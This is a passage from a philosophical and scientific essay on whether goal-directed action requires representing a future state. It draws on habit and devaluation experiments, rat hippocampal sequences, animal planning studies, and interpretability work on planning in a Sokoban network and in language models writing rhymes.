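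It is unclear how well model-based and model-free learning match goal-directed acts and habits. A habit in the older sense links a situation to a response and includes no value. Bernhard Hommel complains in *Binary Theorizing Does Not Account for Action Control* that no coherent theory explains how the two systems work and interact. In people, only the match between model-based learning and goal-directed action has held up. Three studies estimated how far each participant relied on either kind of learning in a game of sequential choices. Participants who relied more on model-based learning adjusted better to devaluation, but the model-free estimates were unrelated to how well participants adjusted.

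### Trying to create habits in people

Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported in 2009 that Adams's result holds for people too. Their participants lay in a brain scanner and pressed keys for two snacks. After eating their fill of one snack, people who had practiced for one day pressed less for it, while those who had practiced for three days kept pressing. The groups had only 16 and 15 people.

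de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, tried five times to produce habits by practice, twice by repeating Tricomi's procedure outside a scanner:

| Task | Participants | Less practice | More practice | How the outcome lost its value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing pedals to avoid shocks | 74 | 2 trials per signal | 33 trials | Experimenters disconnected the electrodes on one wrist |
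| Pressing pedals to avoid loud noise | 72 | 4 trials per signal | 48 or 96 trials | Experimenters removed one earpiece |
| Pressing keys for coins | 43 | 32 trials per picture | 160 trials | Participants learned that some coins now cost them points |
| Pressing keys for snacks, New York | 64 | 1,897 presses on average | 8,642 presses | Participants ate one snack until they wanted no more |
| Pressing keys for snacks, Amsterdam | 51 | 2,105 presses on average | 11,407 presses | Participants ate one snack until they wanted no more |

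Participants adjusted in every experiment. In the first, they cut their responses by 74 per cent on the side where shocks had become impossible and by 2 per cent on the other. More practice did not make them clearly less flexible in any of the five. The noise experiment came closest to showing such an effect, but the people with 96 trials per signal did no worse than those with four. In each of the last three experiments, the data were about four times as probable if practice made no difference to flexibility as they were if it did.

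Eva Pool and colleagues ran Tricomi's task at several laboratories and again found no effect of practice. Rani Gera and colleagues ran it in a scanner again, in case the scanner's noise and stress had mattered, and also found no effect. Both teams noticed that most participants hardly changed their behaviour after devaluation, even those who had practised little. They concluded that the task produces habits within a single day, so further practice cannot add to them.

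In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) think most of these people had no habit but either still wanted the snack, which they could take home, or preferred pressing a key to doing nothing. To remove such motives, the researchers replaced the snacks with pictures of gold and diamonds that were worth money, and later announced that one of the two would now lose money. Of 107 participants, 71 adjusted their responses strongly, and many of the other 36 adjusted to some extent. Among those who adjusted strongly were 31 of the 55 people who had practiced for one day and 40 of the 52 who had practiced for three. If one day were enough to create firm habits, we would expect most people in both groups to have failed to adjust.

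Participants who adjusted less also tended to rate the devalued picture as less unpleasant, with a correlation of 0.32. The correlations in the data from Pool's and Gera's teams were 0.20 and 0.28. These are weak, so still liking the snack probably does not fully explain why some participants adjusted less. Announcing that gold now costs money may also prompt people to think about what they are doing, which would make them less likely to act from habit. Even so, persisting in an act is poor evidence of habit unless we know that the person no longer wants the result.

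Contingency degradation has been no more successful. In *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) had 50 people respond to shapes on a screen for coins. Over three days, participants practiced with one shape for 48 minutes and another for 12. During practice, a response earned coins with probability 0.6, and doing nothing earned none. In the test, doing nothing earned coins with probability 0.9, so Δ*P*, the difference between the two probabilities, fell from 0.6 to minus 0.3, and responding now earned less than doing nothing. The average response rate fell from 0.90 to 0.38 per second for the more practiced shape, and from 0.88 to 0.36 for the other. Practice had no detectable effect in two further experiments either.

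People may still have habits. When participants must respond almost at once, they make the practised response even after it has become wrong, but they respond correctly when they have longer to prepare. Practice seems to build up a response that people can usually override if they have time. De Wit and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the devaluation test harder to interpret, because someone who keeps working for a worthless outcome may have a strong habit or weak control over an ordinary habit. They suspect that weak control is often the explanation for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, who do badly on these tests.

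A few days may also be too short a time to form a habit. In one diary study, people took 66 days on average, and individuals ranged from 18 to 254 days.

### What passing the test shows

When a rat passes the devaluation test, how much it presses the lever depends on what pellets are worth to it, although there are no pellets in the box. So something in the rat must link pressing with pellets in particular. That link can be wrong, and it is wrong during the test because the experimenter has switched off the supply. What the link stands for also affects how much the rat presses, since an aversion to a food that the lever never produced would not have the same effect. The link therefore seems to represent pellets as the result of pressing, even though no pellet has arrived when the rat chooses.

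This may have a simpler explanation, in which the lever reminds the rat of pellets, the memory makes it feel sick, and the feeling stops it from pressing. On this account, the rat represents pellets but not getting one, and it has no state with the direction of fit of an intention. An experiment with people shows that a reminder can affect behaviour. Participants pressed one key for popcorn and another for M&Ms. A picture they associated with popcorn made them favour the popcorn key, even when they had eaten so much popcorn that they no longer wanted it. Without such a picture, the same people took account of what they wanted.

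So a thought of popcorn can lead someone to the popcorn key in at least two ways, and popcorn is her goal in only one of them. Passing the devaluation test is evidence that popcorn is her goal, because in that case the thought leads her to act only as long as she wants popcorn. The evidence is stronger when a rat with two acts and two foods keeps choosing the act that leads to the food it likes. This is not proof, since an engineer could build a device that labels each act with a type of food and lowers the value of a label after illness. But even this device would have to record which outcome each act leads to and use that record before acting, which is already a modest way of representing an end. It does not involve picturing the pellet in the tray, and recordings from animals' brains are better evidence of whether animals do that.

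The two criteria also distinguish a plain thermostat from an agent more clearly than its normal operation does. If someone turns the dial down, the heating goes off at once, without any new learning, so the thermostat seems to pass something like the desire test. But if someone miswires the system so that switching it on cools the room, the thermostat will keep it running as the room gets colder, like the chicks chasing their bowl. This supports Wiegman's point that a thermostat has no information about what turning on the heating does.

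However, these results cannot establish that goal-directed action requires a represented goal. In *Instrumental Actions*, a set of lecture notes, Butterfill quotes Dickinson's definition of a goal-directed action, under which a representation of the outcome's present value must help produce the action. Pezzulo and two co-authors also include representations of desired outcomes in their definition in *The why, what, where, when and how of goal-directed choice*. If "goal-directed" means this, the requirement is true by definition, regardless of how the rats behave. Hommel suggests in *GOALIATH* that definitions like Heyes and Dickinson's contain more theory than they need. The experiments do establish that two pieces of behaviour can look the same but differ in whether they depend on the value of their outcome, and that a represented outcome best explains the difference.

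### Whether a habitual act is an action

A well-practised rat will press a lever for pellets it will not eat, and Butterfill argues that its pressing is still directed at pellets. The link between the lever and pressing grew strong because pressing brought pellets, and such links exist so that animals can keep getting what has rewarded them. The rat therefore presses in order to get pellets, even though it does not want them now and is not relying on any belief about what pressing does.

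This is Larry Wright's formula again, and it has the same weakness. It shows that the pressing has a function, but not that getting pellets is the rat's goal. If it were, we would expect the rat to do something with the pellets when they came.

Habits are also a problem for the theory that an action is an event with the right kind of link to an intention. In another set of notes, *The Problem of Action meets Habitual Processes*, Butterfill imagines someone who has trained herself to exercise as soon as her alarm goes off. She now has a partner who sleeps later, and her only concern is not to wake them. One morning she is dismayed to find herself exercising vigorously. Her exercising goes against her intention, but it would be strange to class it with things that merely happen to her, like being tickled in her sleep.

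One reply is that her old intention to get fit still influences what she does, through the habit it created. That may be true of her, but people also acquire habits they never intended, such as eating chocolate after every meal. Another reply is that the theory applies only to intentional actions. Butterfill points out that this makes the theory much less interesting and leaves us without an account of what separates other actions from mere happenings.

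A better reply separates a larger act, such as eating stale popcorn, from the smaller acts that make it up, such as reaching for the box. In a study at a cinema, people with a strong habit of eating popcorn at films ate more of it than others did, even when it was stale and they disliked it. In a meeting room the habit made no such difference. Eating stale popcorn in the cinema may not have served any goal the habitual eaters had. But they still reached for the box, took hold of some popcorn and brought it to their mouths, and they would have reached further if a neighbour had moved the box away. Butterfill notes that motor representations may guide such movements without any intention. This is compatible with the representational requirement, since a motor representation can represent an outcome such as having hold of the popcorn.

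On this view a habitual act is usually an action, but its goal is narrower than it appears. The exerciser does her press-ups on purpose, in that she is trying to push herself off the floor, but she is not doing them to get fit. Likewise, a woman who opens her window out of habit when she can see smoke outside is still acting, and she may represent the open window as she reaches for the latch, but she is not opening it to air the room. On an ordinary morning, when she would also like fresh air, the habit and the wish would produce the same movement. Whether she is then acting for fresh air depends on whether the wish contributes to the movement, and one could find out only by seeing what she does when she no longer has the wish.

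## Signs of represented futures in people and animals

When a rat stops pressing for pellets it no longer wants, psychologists infer that it had represented pellets as the result of pressing. They infer this from the rat's behavior, which does not show what goes on in the rat before it acts. Other researchers have looked for more direct signs of a represented future by measuring how quickly people press keys, recording from rats' brains, or watching whether animals and children prepare for future events.

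### Acts that begin with the idea of their effects

The German philosopher Hermann Lotze proposed in 1852 that the idea of an act's effect can set off the act, and the American psychologist William James took up the proposal in 1890. Psychologists call this the ideomotor theory. James gave the example of lying in bed on a cold morning. We tell ourselves that we must get up, but the thought of the cold keeps us where we are. Then for a moment we forget the cold, the idea of getting up meets no resistance, and we find that we are up. James thought the idea was enough to get us up, without a further command to the muscles.

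The theory has to explain how the thought of fresh air could move the right muscles. In *GOALIATH*, Bernhard Hommel traces its history and gives a modern answer, which in the case of a window would run as follows:

1. A child pushes a latch without meaning to open anything. The window swings open and she feels cool air.
2. Her brain links the movement with the feeling of cool air that followed it.
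3. The link works in both directions, so when she later thinks of cool air, the thought activates the movement that once produced it.

On this account, infants acquire possible goals by finding out what their movements do, rather than being born with goals that they then learn to reach.

Birgit Elsner and Hommel tested the third step in 2001. Janczyk, Giesen and colleagues (2022), in *Perception and action as viewed from the Theory of Event Coding*, repeated one of their experiments with 120 people in four German laboratories:

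1. Participants press a left or a right key 200 times, choosing freely but using both about equally often. One key always produces a low tone and the other a high tone. The experimenters describe the tones as irrelevant.
2. In the test, a sound comes first. If it is one of the two tones, participants press whichever key they like. If it is a bell, as it is half the time, they must not press at all, which discourages them from choosing a key in advance.
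3. The experimenters count how often people press the key that used to produce the tone they have just heard.

People chose that key 57.5 per cent of the time, when chance would give 50. The average exceeded chance by 0.49 of the standard deviation between people, about half the 0.94 that Elsner and Hommel had found with a much smaller group. Individuals ranged from 25 to 99 per cent, and some had probably decided to match the tones. When Janczyk and colleagues left out those with the most extreme scores, the average fell to 54.7 per cent, still above chance, so the effect is real but small.

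It also has limited bearing on action, because the participants heard the tone before they pressed. Ziessler, Nattkemper and Vogt (2012) object in *The Activation of Effect Codes in Response Preparation* that people in such experiments may think of the effect only because the experimenter has just presented it. By contrast, someone who airs a room has to think of fresh air while the air is still stale.

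An experiment that Wilfried Kunde published in 2001 avoids this problem. Participants press one of four keys in a row according to the colour of a circle, and each press lights up one of four squares on the screen. In half of the session the square is in the same position as the key, and in the other half it is two places away. Janczyk and colleagues found that people pressed 15 milliseconds sooner when the positions matched. The light came on only after the press, so it could not have affected how soon they pressed. Their expectation of the light could have, since it was there beforehand. (This effect too was much smaller than in the original study, which had ten participants.)

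Ziessler's group used a different method, in which people prepare a response and hold it back until a go signal appears. Harrison and Ziessler (2016), in *Effect Anticipation Affects Perceptual, Cognitive, and Motor Phases of Response Preparation*, report that participants responded sooner when the signal matched the effect they had learned to expect. When the researchers repeated the experiment while recording the brain's electrical activity, the brain's response to the signal also depended on whether it matched.

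These experiments are good evidence that people represent the effects of their movements before they move. But the participants did not want the tones or lights. They pressed keys because the experimenters had asked them to, and they represented the tone or light as an expected result. This representation has the direction of fit of a belief, like the expectation in Castelfranchi's anticipatory classifier. Hommel similarly notes that a stimulus could trigger an act automatically while the person still expected the outcome, and that the expectation might be a by-product that plays no part in causing the movement.

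He therefore uses a stricter working definition, in which a goal is whatever allows an agent to represent something of the outcome beforehand, register how far the actual outcome differs from it, and behave differently in the same situation. People plainly register such differences. Someone who hits the wrong key often presses the right one immediately, without being told of the mistake. The third requirement, being able to behave differently in the same situation, excludes automatic responses, since the same stimulus would always trigger them.

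On Hommel's theory, several criteria guide action at once, so a goal need not be a single picture of an end state. Some criteria come from bodily needs, some from lasting ambitions and some from instructions, and together they favour whichever stored act has effects that satisfy them best. For example, a woman who wants her room fresh, warm and quiet may open the window an inch, although having it open an inch was never her aim. This account is more realistic about everyday action than one in which people pursue one goal at a time. It still fits the representational requirement, because each criterion specifies something about what the outcome should be like.

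### Reading a place from a rat's brain

Neuroscientists can look for represented futures more directly in the hippocampus, a brain area important for memory and navigation. It contains place cells, each of which fires mainly when the animal is in a particular place. Researchers first record how often each cell fires at each place as a rat explores. They can then infer a place from the cells' firing.

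Let *f*ᵢ(*x*) be the usual firing rate of cell *i* when the rat is at place *x*, and let *n*ᵢ be the number of times the cell fires in a short interval Δ*t*. If the decoder treats every place as equally likely beforehand, the probability that the firing corresponds to *x* is proportional to

∏ *f*ᵢ(*x*)^*n*ᵢ × exp(−Δ*t* ∑ *f*ᵢ(*x*)).

Suppose one cell fires 20 times a second at the start of a corridor and once a second at the end, and another does the reverse. A camera shows the rat sitting at the start, but during a 20-millisecond interval the first cell is silent and the second fires twice. The exponential term is the same for both places, because the two rates total 21 at each. The remaining term is 1² = 1 for the start and 20² = 400 for the end, so the firing fits the end of the corridor 400 times better than the start.

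A result like this could be a decoding error, so researchers use many more cells and look for a series of decoded places that forms a continuous path. In *Hippocampal place cell sequences depict future paths to remembered goals*, Pfeiffer and Foster (2013) recorded from up to 250 cells at a time and found 2,028 such paths. They then shuffled the cells' identities, or moved the places where the cells usually fired, to see how often chance would produce a path as good. The probability was 0.02 or less for each of the 2,028 paths.

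An experimenter can decode information from the cells' firing without showing that the firing guides the rat's behavior, which it would have to do to count as a representation.

### Paths the rat has not yet taken

Rats sometimes stop at a junction and turn their heads one way and then the other. Adam Johnson and David Redish recorded from place cells in 2007 while rats did this. *The hippocampus and exploration* describes how the cells fired in a coordinated way outside their usual places at a junction where a mistake had serious consequences. The position decoded from their firing moved ahead of the rat, down one arm and then the other, while the rat stayed at the junction.

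Pfeiffer and Foster wanted to know whether such sequences lead to a goal that the rat remembers. They put four rats in an arena two metres square with 36 small wells in the floor. The rats alternated between searching for chocolate in a well they could not predict and returning to a "home" well. The home well always held chocolate, but its location changed each day. For the first 19 trials of each day, every return began from a new place, so the rat could not repeat a practised route.

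When the rats paused, their cells fired in sequences that lasted about a tenth of a second and traced paths of between 40 centimetres and two metres. Sequences that began elsewhere in the arena ended more often at the home well than at any other well. The sequences matched the path the rat was about to take better than the one it had just taken, even on the new routes and when the rat was about to go somewhere other than home. The rats were not especially likely to be facing along the upcoming path, so the cells were not just responding to the view.

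Sequences can also run through places the rat has never been. In one experiment, rats saw food in a maze arm that they could not yet enter. *Hippocampal place cells construct reward related sequences through unexplored space* reports that while the rats rested afterwards, their cells fired in sequences that matched the order in which the same cells fired when the rats later ran along the arm.

A rat can also represent possible paths without stopping to look around. In *Constant Sub-second Cycling between Representations of Possible Futures in the Hippocampus*, Kay, Chung and colleagues (2020) recorded from 12 rats as they ran towards a fork. Cells for the left arm and cells for the right arm fired alternately, representing each arm for about an eighth of a second. The rat can take only one arm at a time, so at least one of the two represented journeys is not about to happen. *Imagination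 as a fundamental function of the hippocampus* interprets such firing as representing "non-actual hypotheticals" in general, and not only what the animal expects to happen next.

### Whether the sequences guide the choice

Kay and colleagues found that as a rat approached the fork, the arm represented in its brain did not reliably predict which arm it chose. We would expect this if the rat was considering both arms, but also if the alternation between them had nothing to do with choosing.

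More recent work supports the second explanation of the alternation. In *Left–right-alternating theta sweeps in entorhinal–hippocampal maps of space*, Vollan, Gardner and colleagues (2025) recorded from 16 rats looking for crumbs in an open arena with no fork. The decoded position swept out from the rat several times a second, about 24 degrees to the left of its head and then about 24 degrees to the right. Sweeps alternated in 80 per cent of sets of three in a row, compared with 61 per cent when the researchers shuffled their directions. The sweeps reached into places the rat could not enter, and they continued during dreaming sleep. A fairly simple mechanism may produce these alternating sweeps. In *A systems model of alternating theta sweeps via firing rate adaptation*, simulated cells that have just fired briefly become less responsive, so the next sweep goes to the other side.

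In *Decoding Medial Entorhinal Cortical Dynamics Produces Planning‐Like Alternations in Hippocampal theta Sequences*, Nakano, Barry and Clopath (2026) looked at rats in a maze with forks. The sweeps alternated at the forks, but they also alternated on the way back, when only one choice was ever correct, and at corners where the rat could turn only one way. Alternation at a fork is therefore poor evidence that a rat is weighing its options.

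*Hippocampal theta sweeps indicate goal direction during navigation* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence that sweeps can be about a goal. It analyses recordings from five rats in a maze of 61 hexagonal platforms. A rat waits on one platform until two neighbouring platforms rise, then steps onto one of them. It often has to move sideways or away from the food, so the direction of the goal can be distinguished from the direction in which the rat is moving or facing. Across more than 137,000 sweeps, the decoded position tended to move towards the remembered goal, whichever way the rat was going. When the experimenters moved the goal, the sweeps favoured the new location over the old one.

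The sweeps also pointed more consistently at the goal before a rat chose the better platform than before it chose the worse one. But they did not predict the direction of its next step, so they seem to carry information about where the food is rather than how the rat will move. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that experiments that disrupt the sweeps are still needed to test whether they help the rat choose. An earlier study, *Hippocampal place cell sequences differ during correct and error trials*, found a weaker connection with success. Sequences running ahead of the rats grew longer as the rats learned where the reward was, on both correct and error trials.

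Mesa (2026) reports in *New findings begin to resolve theta sweep debate* that researchers are converging on a combined view, in which sweeps scan from side to side by default and turn towards a target when the animal pursues one. *Adaptive modulation of theta sweeps in the brain's navigation circuit*, by some of the researchers who had described the default pattern, reports on rats chasing food that dangled from a string. The rats' sweeps narrowed and pointed at the food, and when a rat lost track of it, the sweeps turned towards it before the rat did. Edvard Moser, who took part in the study, is tempted to describe this as attention.

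If the sweep is attention, it may not represent a state that does not yet exist. The dangling food already exists, as does a well full of chocolate on the other side of an arena, so a sweep towards either could just represent where it is, much as a torpedo picks up signals from a ship. But the rat is not there yet, and the sweep might represent its being there. The best reason to think so is that the cells normally fire when the rat is in a particular place, so their firing in sequence resembles what will happen in its brain when it makes the journey. This reading is plausible, but it depends on how the rest of the brain uses the signal.

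Only a few experiments test that use. In 2012, Shantanu Jadhav and colleagues trained rats in a W-shaped maze. From the centre arm, a rat had to go to whichever outer arm it had not just visited, and from an outer arm it had to return to the centre. The experimenters detected the bursts of brain activity in which sequences usually occur and cut each one short with an electrical pulse. The rats became worse at choosing between the outer arms but were as good as before at returning to the centre. So these bursts contribute to some choices, but they may do so by helping the rat remember where it has just been rather than by helping it work out where to go next.

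The sequences may guide behavior indirectly. *Predictive Place-Cell Sequences for Goal-Finding Emerge from Goal Memory* points out that Pfeiffer and Foster's rats usually produced several sequences in different directions before setting off for home. If each sequence were an instruction, the rats would have had conflicting instructions.

### Storing food for the next morning

Someone who packs a lunch after a large breakfast is preparing for a need she does not have yet. In 2007 Caroline Raby and colleagues asked whether western scrub jays, which hide food and come back for it, can do something similar:

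1. On some mornings a jay wakes up in a room where it gets breakfast. On others it wakes up in a room where it gets none. Each bird has three mornings in each room.
2. In the evenings the bird gets only powdered nuts, which it cannot store.
3. One evening, without warning, the experimenters give it whole nuts and a tray for hiding them in each room.

The birds put about three times as many nuts in the room without breakfast as in the other room. They had never been able to store food there before, so earlier rewards for storing it could not explain the result. In a second experiment, the birds got breakfast in both rooms, with peanuts in one and dog food in the other. They tended to store each food in the room that usually lacked it.

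Thomas Suddendorf and Michael Corballis suggested simpler explanations that don't require a jay to represent itself eating breakfast. The jays may have come to associate one room with being hungry, and this association may have prompted them to store food there. In the second experiment, they may just tend to spread each kind of food around.

Later work has weakened the case for planning. In 2021 Piero Amodio and colleagues gave Eurasian jays a test in which planning for a particular morning would lead to one pattern of storing, and a learned habit of storing food where it had been scarce would lead to another. The jays showed neither pattern and spread the food about evenly. In 2023 Johanni Brea, Nicola Clayton (one of Raby's co-authors) and Wulfram Gerstner built a computer model of a food-storing bird that has hunger, memory and the ability to learn from rewards, but does not simulate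 the future. The model could account for the results of 28 experiments.

Even if the jays anticipate breakfast, they need not think of it as happening tomorrow. *The recursive grammar of mental time travel* discusses the possibility that animals act with reference to future events without representing them as happening at any particular time. Such a jay would still meet the representational requirement by representing food in the bare room as something to bring about.

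### Covering both exits

Redshaw and Suddendorf (2016) tested whether children and apes can prepare for two mutually exclusive futures. They dropped an item into the top of a tube shaped like an upside-down Y. It could fall out of either opening at the bottom, and nobody watching could tell which. Anyone who held a hand under each opening would always catch it.

Researchers tested 90 children between two and four years old and eight apes (chimpanzees and orangutans). On the first trial, none of the youngest children covered both openings, but most of the four-year-olds did. The apes typically covered only one opening, on the first trial and later ones.

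The first trial matters because a child who covers both openings only after several misses may just have learned what works. Learning could also explain why the apes did not improve. An ape that covers one opening catches the item about half the time, which may be enough reward to keep it doing the same thing. In 2020, Brian Leahy and Susan Carey suggested another explanation, that young children imagine one outcome and treat it as what will happen. On this view, a two-year-old with a hand under the left opening represents the item coming out on the left, and does not represent that it might come out on the right.

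Apes may do better when they have something to lose. In 2023 Jan Engelmann and colleagues gave chimpanzees two pieces of food, and a human competitor tried to steal one. The chimpanzees protected both pieces more often when they couldn't tell which one the competitor was after than when they could. They may have seen the two possible thefts as alternatives, or they may have responded to each as a separate threat.

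Covering only one opening is not evidence against a represented goal. A two-year-old who holds out a hand before the item has fallen is trying to catch it, and seems to have the catch in mind. She lacks the idea that more than one outcome is possible. Similarly, a rat whose brain represents the left arm of a maze and then the right need not represent them as alternatives. Goal-directed action requires representing at most the one goal the agent is acting for. Preparing for several possible futures is a further ability.

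### From some actions to all

People's expectations of tones and lights and rats' sequences towards chocolate offer some support for the view that goal-directed action requires representing a future state. In each case, something inside the agent corresponds to an outcome it has not yet reached. But the view is about all goal-directed action, and no number of such cases can rule out a goal-directed action that involves no represented future.

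Some of the same experiments contain possible exceptions. When Janczyk and colleagues divided the responses in Kunde's task by speed, there was no sign in the fastest fifth that people had anticipated the light. Jadhav's rats kept returning to the centre arm after the experimenters had disrupted the sequences. A defender of the requirement can reply that the fast responders still anticipated the feel of the key, and that the rats represented the centre arm in some other way. These replies may well be right, but they would protect the requirement from any result unless the defender can say what would count as finding no representation.

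In 1984, the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg described imaginary vehicles, made of a few sensors wired to motors, that would seem to an observer to seek out a light or flee from it. Nothing inside them anticipates reaching the light. Hommel uses them to argue that behaviour can look goal-directed when the only goal is in the observer's head. Anyone using such a vehicle as a counterexample to the requirement would likewise have to show that it acts for an end, and recordings from its wires could not settle that.

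## Whether artificial systems represent the ends they reach

Researchers can examine an artificial network much more closely than a rat's brain. They can read every value inside it, change a few of them, and repeat the same test as often as they like. Artificial systems are therefore a good place to look for goals that nothing in the system represents, and for represented goals that no engineer put there.

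### Goals from a history of reward

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that some artificial systems have goals while others have only functions, and that the difference lies in how they learned. AlexNet, a 2012 network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, has only a function. Engineers trained it by supervised learning. For each photograph, the network gives every category a probability and then receives the correct label. An algorithm then adjusts the network's connections to make the correct category more likely next time.

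On Butlin's account, a network that learned to play Atari video games has a goal. It receives the picture on the screen, presses a button, and receives the change in its score, but no information about which button was right. Its actions partly determine the next picture, so to score well it has to learn moves that earn nothing now but lead to places where it can earn points later. Butlin calls such moves instrumental.

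Suppose a controller learns by reward to keep a room warm, and earns a point for every minute at 20 degrees. Shutting the window earns no points itself. If the controller learns to shut it because more points follow, shutting the window is instrumental. A program that labels photographs of windows as open or shut could not learn an instrumental action like this, because its labels do not affect which photograph comes next.

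Butlin was correcting a theory by the philosopher Fred Dretske, who held that a system acts if it has learned to respond to an inner state because that state indicates a feature of its surroundings. A bird that learns to peck at red pellets meets this condition, but so does the image classifier AlexNet, in which a pattern of activity became connected to the label "panda" because it indicates pandas. Butlin therefore adds that the learning must be sensitive to the effects of the system's outputs over a series of interactions with its environment.

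This addition also lets him separate goals from functions, which Larry Wright's formula does not do. A connection in a network has a function if training preserved it because of its effects, but the whole system has a goal only if its training used information about what followed the system's outputs to increase its long-term reward.

None of this requires the system to represent an end state. In Monte Carlo control, a method of learning by reward, the learner plays a game through many times, records how much reward followed each move in each situation, and then favours the moves with the highest averages. It keeps no record of where any move leads, yet Butlin counts it as having a goal. If he is right, the representational requirement is false. But he says he is not describing what it is for a person to have a goal in mind, or what psychologists mean when they contrast goal-directed behaviour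 with habit. A defender of the requirement could accept his distinction and deny that it is about goals in the relevant sense.

A case that Butlin discusses gives the defender some support. Engineers could record what the Atari player does in every situation and use supervised learning to train a second network to play identically. Butlin holds that only the first is an agent, because the second never learned from the results of its moves. He also holds that a reward-trained system remains an agent after engineers switch off its learning. So two systems could make the same moves in every position, with neither able to learn any more, but only one would be trying to win. This is hard to accept. The player's history of reward explains well how its moves came to be useful, but it explains less convincingly what the player is pursuing now.

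### A network that plans its moves

Systems that learn by reward can also come to represent plans. In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. The player cannot pull a box, so one push into a corner can make the puzzle impossible to finish. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines a network that had learned the game on eight-by-eight boards with four boxes and four targets. The network was model-free, with no built-in way of looking ahead, but it had a memory and went through three rounds of internal computation before each move.

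The study had four steps:

1. The researchers guessed what a planner would need to keep track of. For each square, this was whether the player would step onto it later and from which side, and whether the player would push a box off it later and in which direction.
2. They trained simple decoders, called linear probes, to read these facts from the network's activity at the matching position. Each probe had only 160 adjustable numbers, so it could hardly have solved the puzzle itself. Probes that received only the board did far worse.
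3. They drew the decoded directions as arrows on the board and watched them change while the network computed. The arrows joined up into routes from boxes to targets. The network extended some routes forwards from a box and others backwards from a target, and it sometimes replaced a blocked route with a longer one.
4. They edited the arrows to see whether the network's behaviour would change.

For the last step, the researchers built 200 boards on which the player could take a short route or a long one, and 200 on which a box could. Without edits, the network took the short route. The researchers edited its activity at individual squares by adding patterns that a probe associates with labels such as "push right" or "never". They added the "never" pattern along the short route and a direction pattern at the start of the long one. They counted an edit as successful if the network then solved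 the board by the long route, and compared the results with edits of similar size that used random patterns.

| Layer edited | Player's route: real patterns | Player's route: random patterns | Box's route: real patterns | Box's route: random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

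This is better evidence than neuroscientists have from rats. Jadhav's group could only interrupt a rat's place-cell sequences, whereas Bush and colleagues changed what the plan said and got the behaviour that the new plan described. The result also bears on direction of fit. If the arrows had been mere forecasts of what the network was going to do, a false arrow should have left its moves as they were. Instead the moves came to match the arrow, as they would match an intention. (The edits were quite forceful, since the researchers repeated the "never" pattern at every step, and on the box's route the first layer's results were not far above those for random patterns.)

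The plans also seem to help the network solve boards. When the researchers made the network stand still for five moves, the extra computation made its decoded plans more accurate. During training, the plans appeared together with the network's ability to solve more boards when given this extra time.

It is less clear whether the network represents its goal separately from its plans. It has only ever had one task, so the aim of getting boxes onto targets may be built into the way it makes plans. But the last arrow of a planned route represents pushing a box onto a target that is still empty. The network therefore represents an end state that does not yet exist, and this representation helps produce the moves that bring it about. This meets the representational requirement, although nobody designed the network to do so.

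### Choosing a rhyme in advance

Language models such as Claude and GPT write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, which may not require representing an end. Rhyming verse is a useful test of whether they represent one anyway, because a poet who wants the second line to rhyme usually has to prepare for its last word before reaching it.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025) describes a language model that represented the end of a line before writing it. The researchers used a second network to split the activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku into "features", each of which tends to be active for one idea. Given a line ending in "grab it", the model had to write a second line that rhymed, and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." A feature for "rabbit" was already active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line.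 This feature also influenced the words leading up to "rabbit" by activating features for comparisons, which made "like" more probable. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model ended the line with "habit" instead and changed the earlier words to fit.

The researchers then activated features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the chosen word in 70 per cent of cases. In one case, it followed a line ending in "Claude" by writing that the bot "tried to be helpful and green". The planted word guided this line even though it spoiled the rhyme, which is the purpose of choosing a last word in advance. This supports the view that the feature works as a goal for the line, and does not just record which words would rhyme.

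Later researchers asked how common such planning is. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, object that many earlier studies counted a model as planning if a probe could predict its later words. A program that prints 0, 2, 4, 6 is also predictable, but it does not plan. They set two conditions for planning. An inner state must cause the model to produce a particular later word or idea (forward planning), and it must also cause the model to write earlier words that lead up to it (backward planning). Suppose a model completes "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin". It may represent Austin from the start, but it would have written "is" anyway, so it has not worked back from its goal.

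Researchers tested five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. One task was to complete the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is". To write "an", the model has to represent "accountant" already. The two smallest models always wrote "a", while the largest wrote "an" more than 80 per cent of the time. When the researchers switched off the features for the planned noun, the models became worse at writing "an". When they made those features five times stronger, models that had failed did much better.

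The same models planned much less when writing couplets. The largest produced a true rhyme about 60 per cent of the time. There was some forward planning, since editing the features for a rhyme at the end of the first line could change the sound that ended the second. But the words leading up to the new rhyme suited it no better than the original words did. The models usually wrote most of the second line before they retrieved the sound it had to match from the first.

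Two other studies seem to disagree. *What's the plan?* (Maar and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding a pattern of activity at the end of the first line changes both the rhyme and the words leading up to it in many models, and describes this kind of planning as universal. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) reports that only one of the models tested relied on a plan at the line break. Ma and Rui gave each model pairs of first lines with different rhymes, and copied its activity at one position from one line to the other. In Gemma-3-27B, copying the activity at the line break produced the other rhyme up to 63 per cent of the time. In Qwen-3 and Llama-3 models, including one with 70 billion parameters, it had almost no effect. Yet probes could read the coming rhyme at the line break in the largest model of every family, including the models that were not using that information.

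The two results are compatible because they depend on where the edit is made. In most models, the edit changes the rhyme only if it affects the last word of the first line. But the model must rhyme with that word, so changing how the model represents it is much like giving the model a different first line, and the rhyme would change whether or not the model had planned anything. An effect at the line break is better evidence of planning, because the first line is over by then and the model could have begun to prepare the rhyme. Ma and Rui traced the effect in Gemma to five small components that carry information from the last word to the line break. These accounted for about 90 per cent of the effect, but the exact figures are uncertain because the study used only five pairs of lines.

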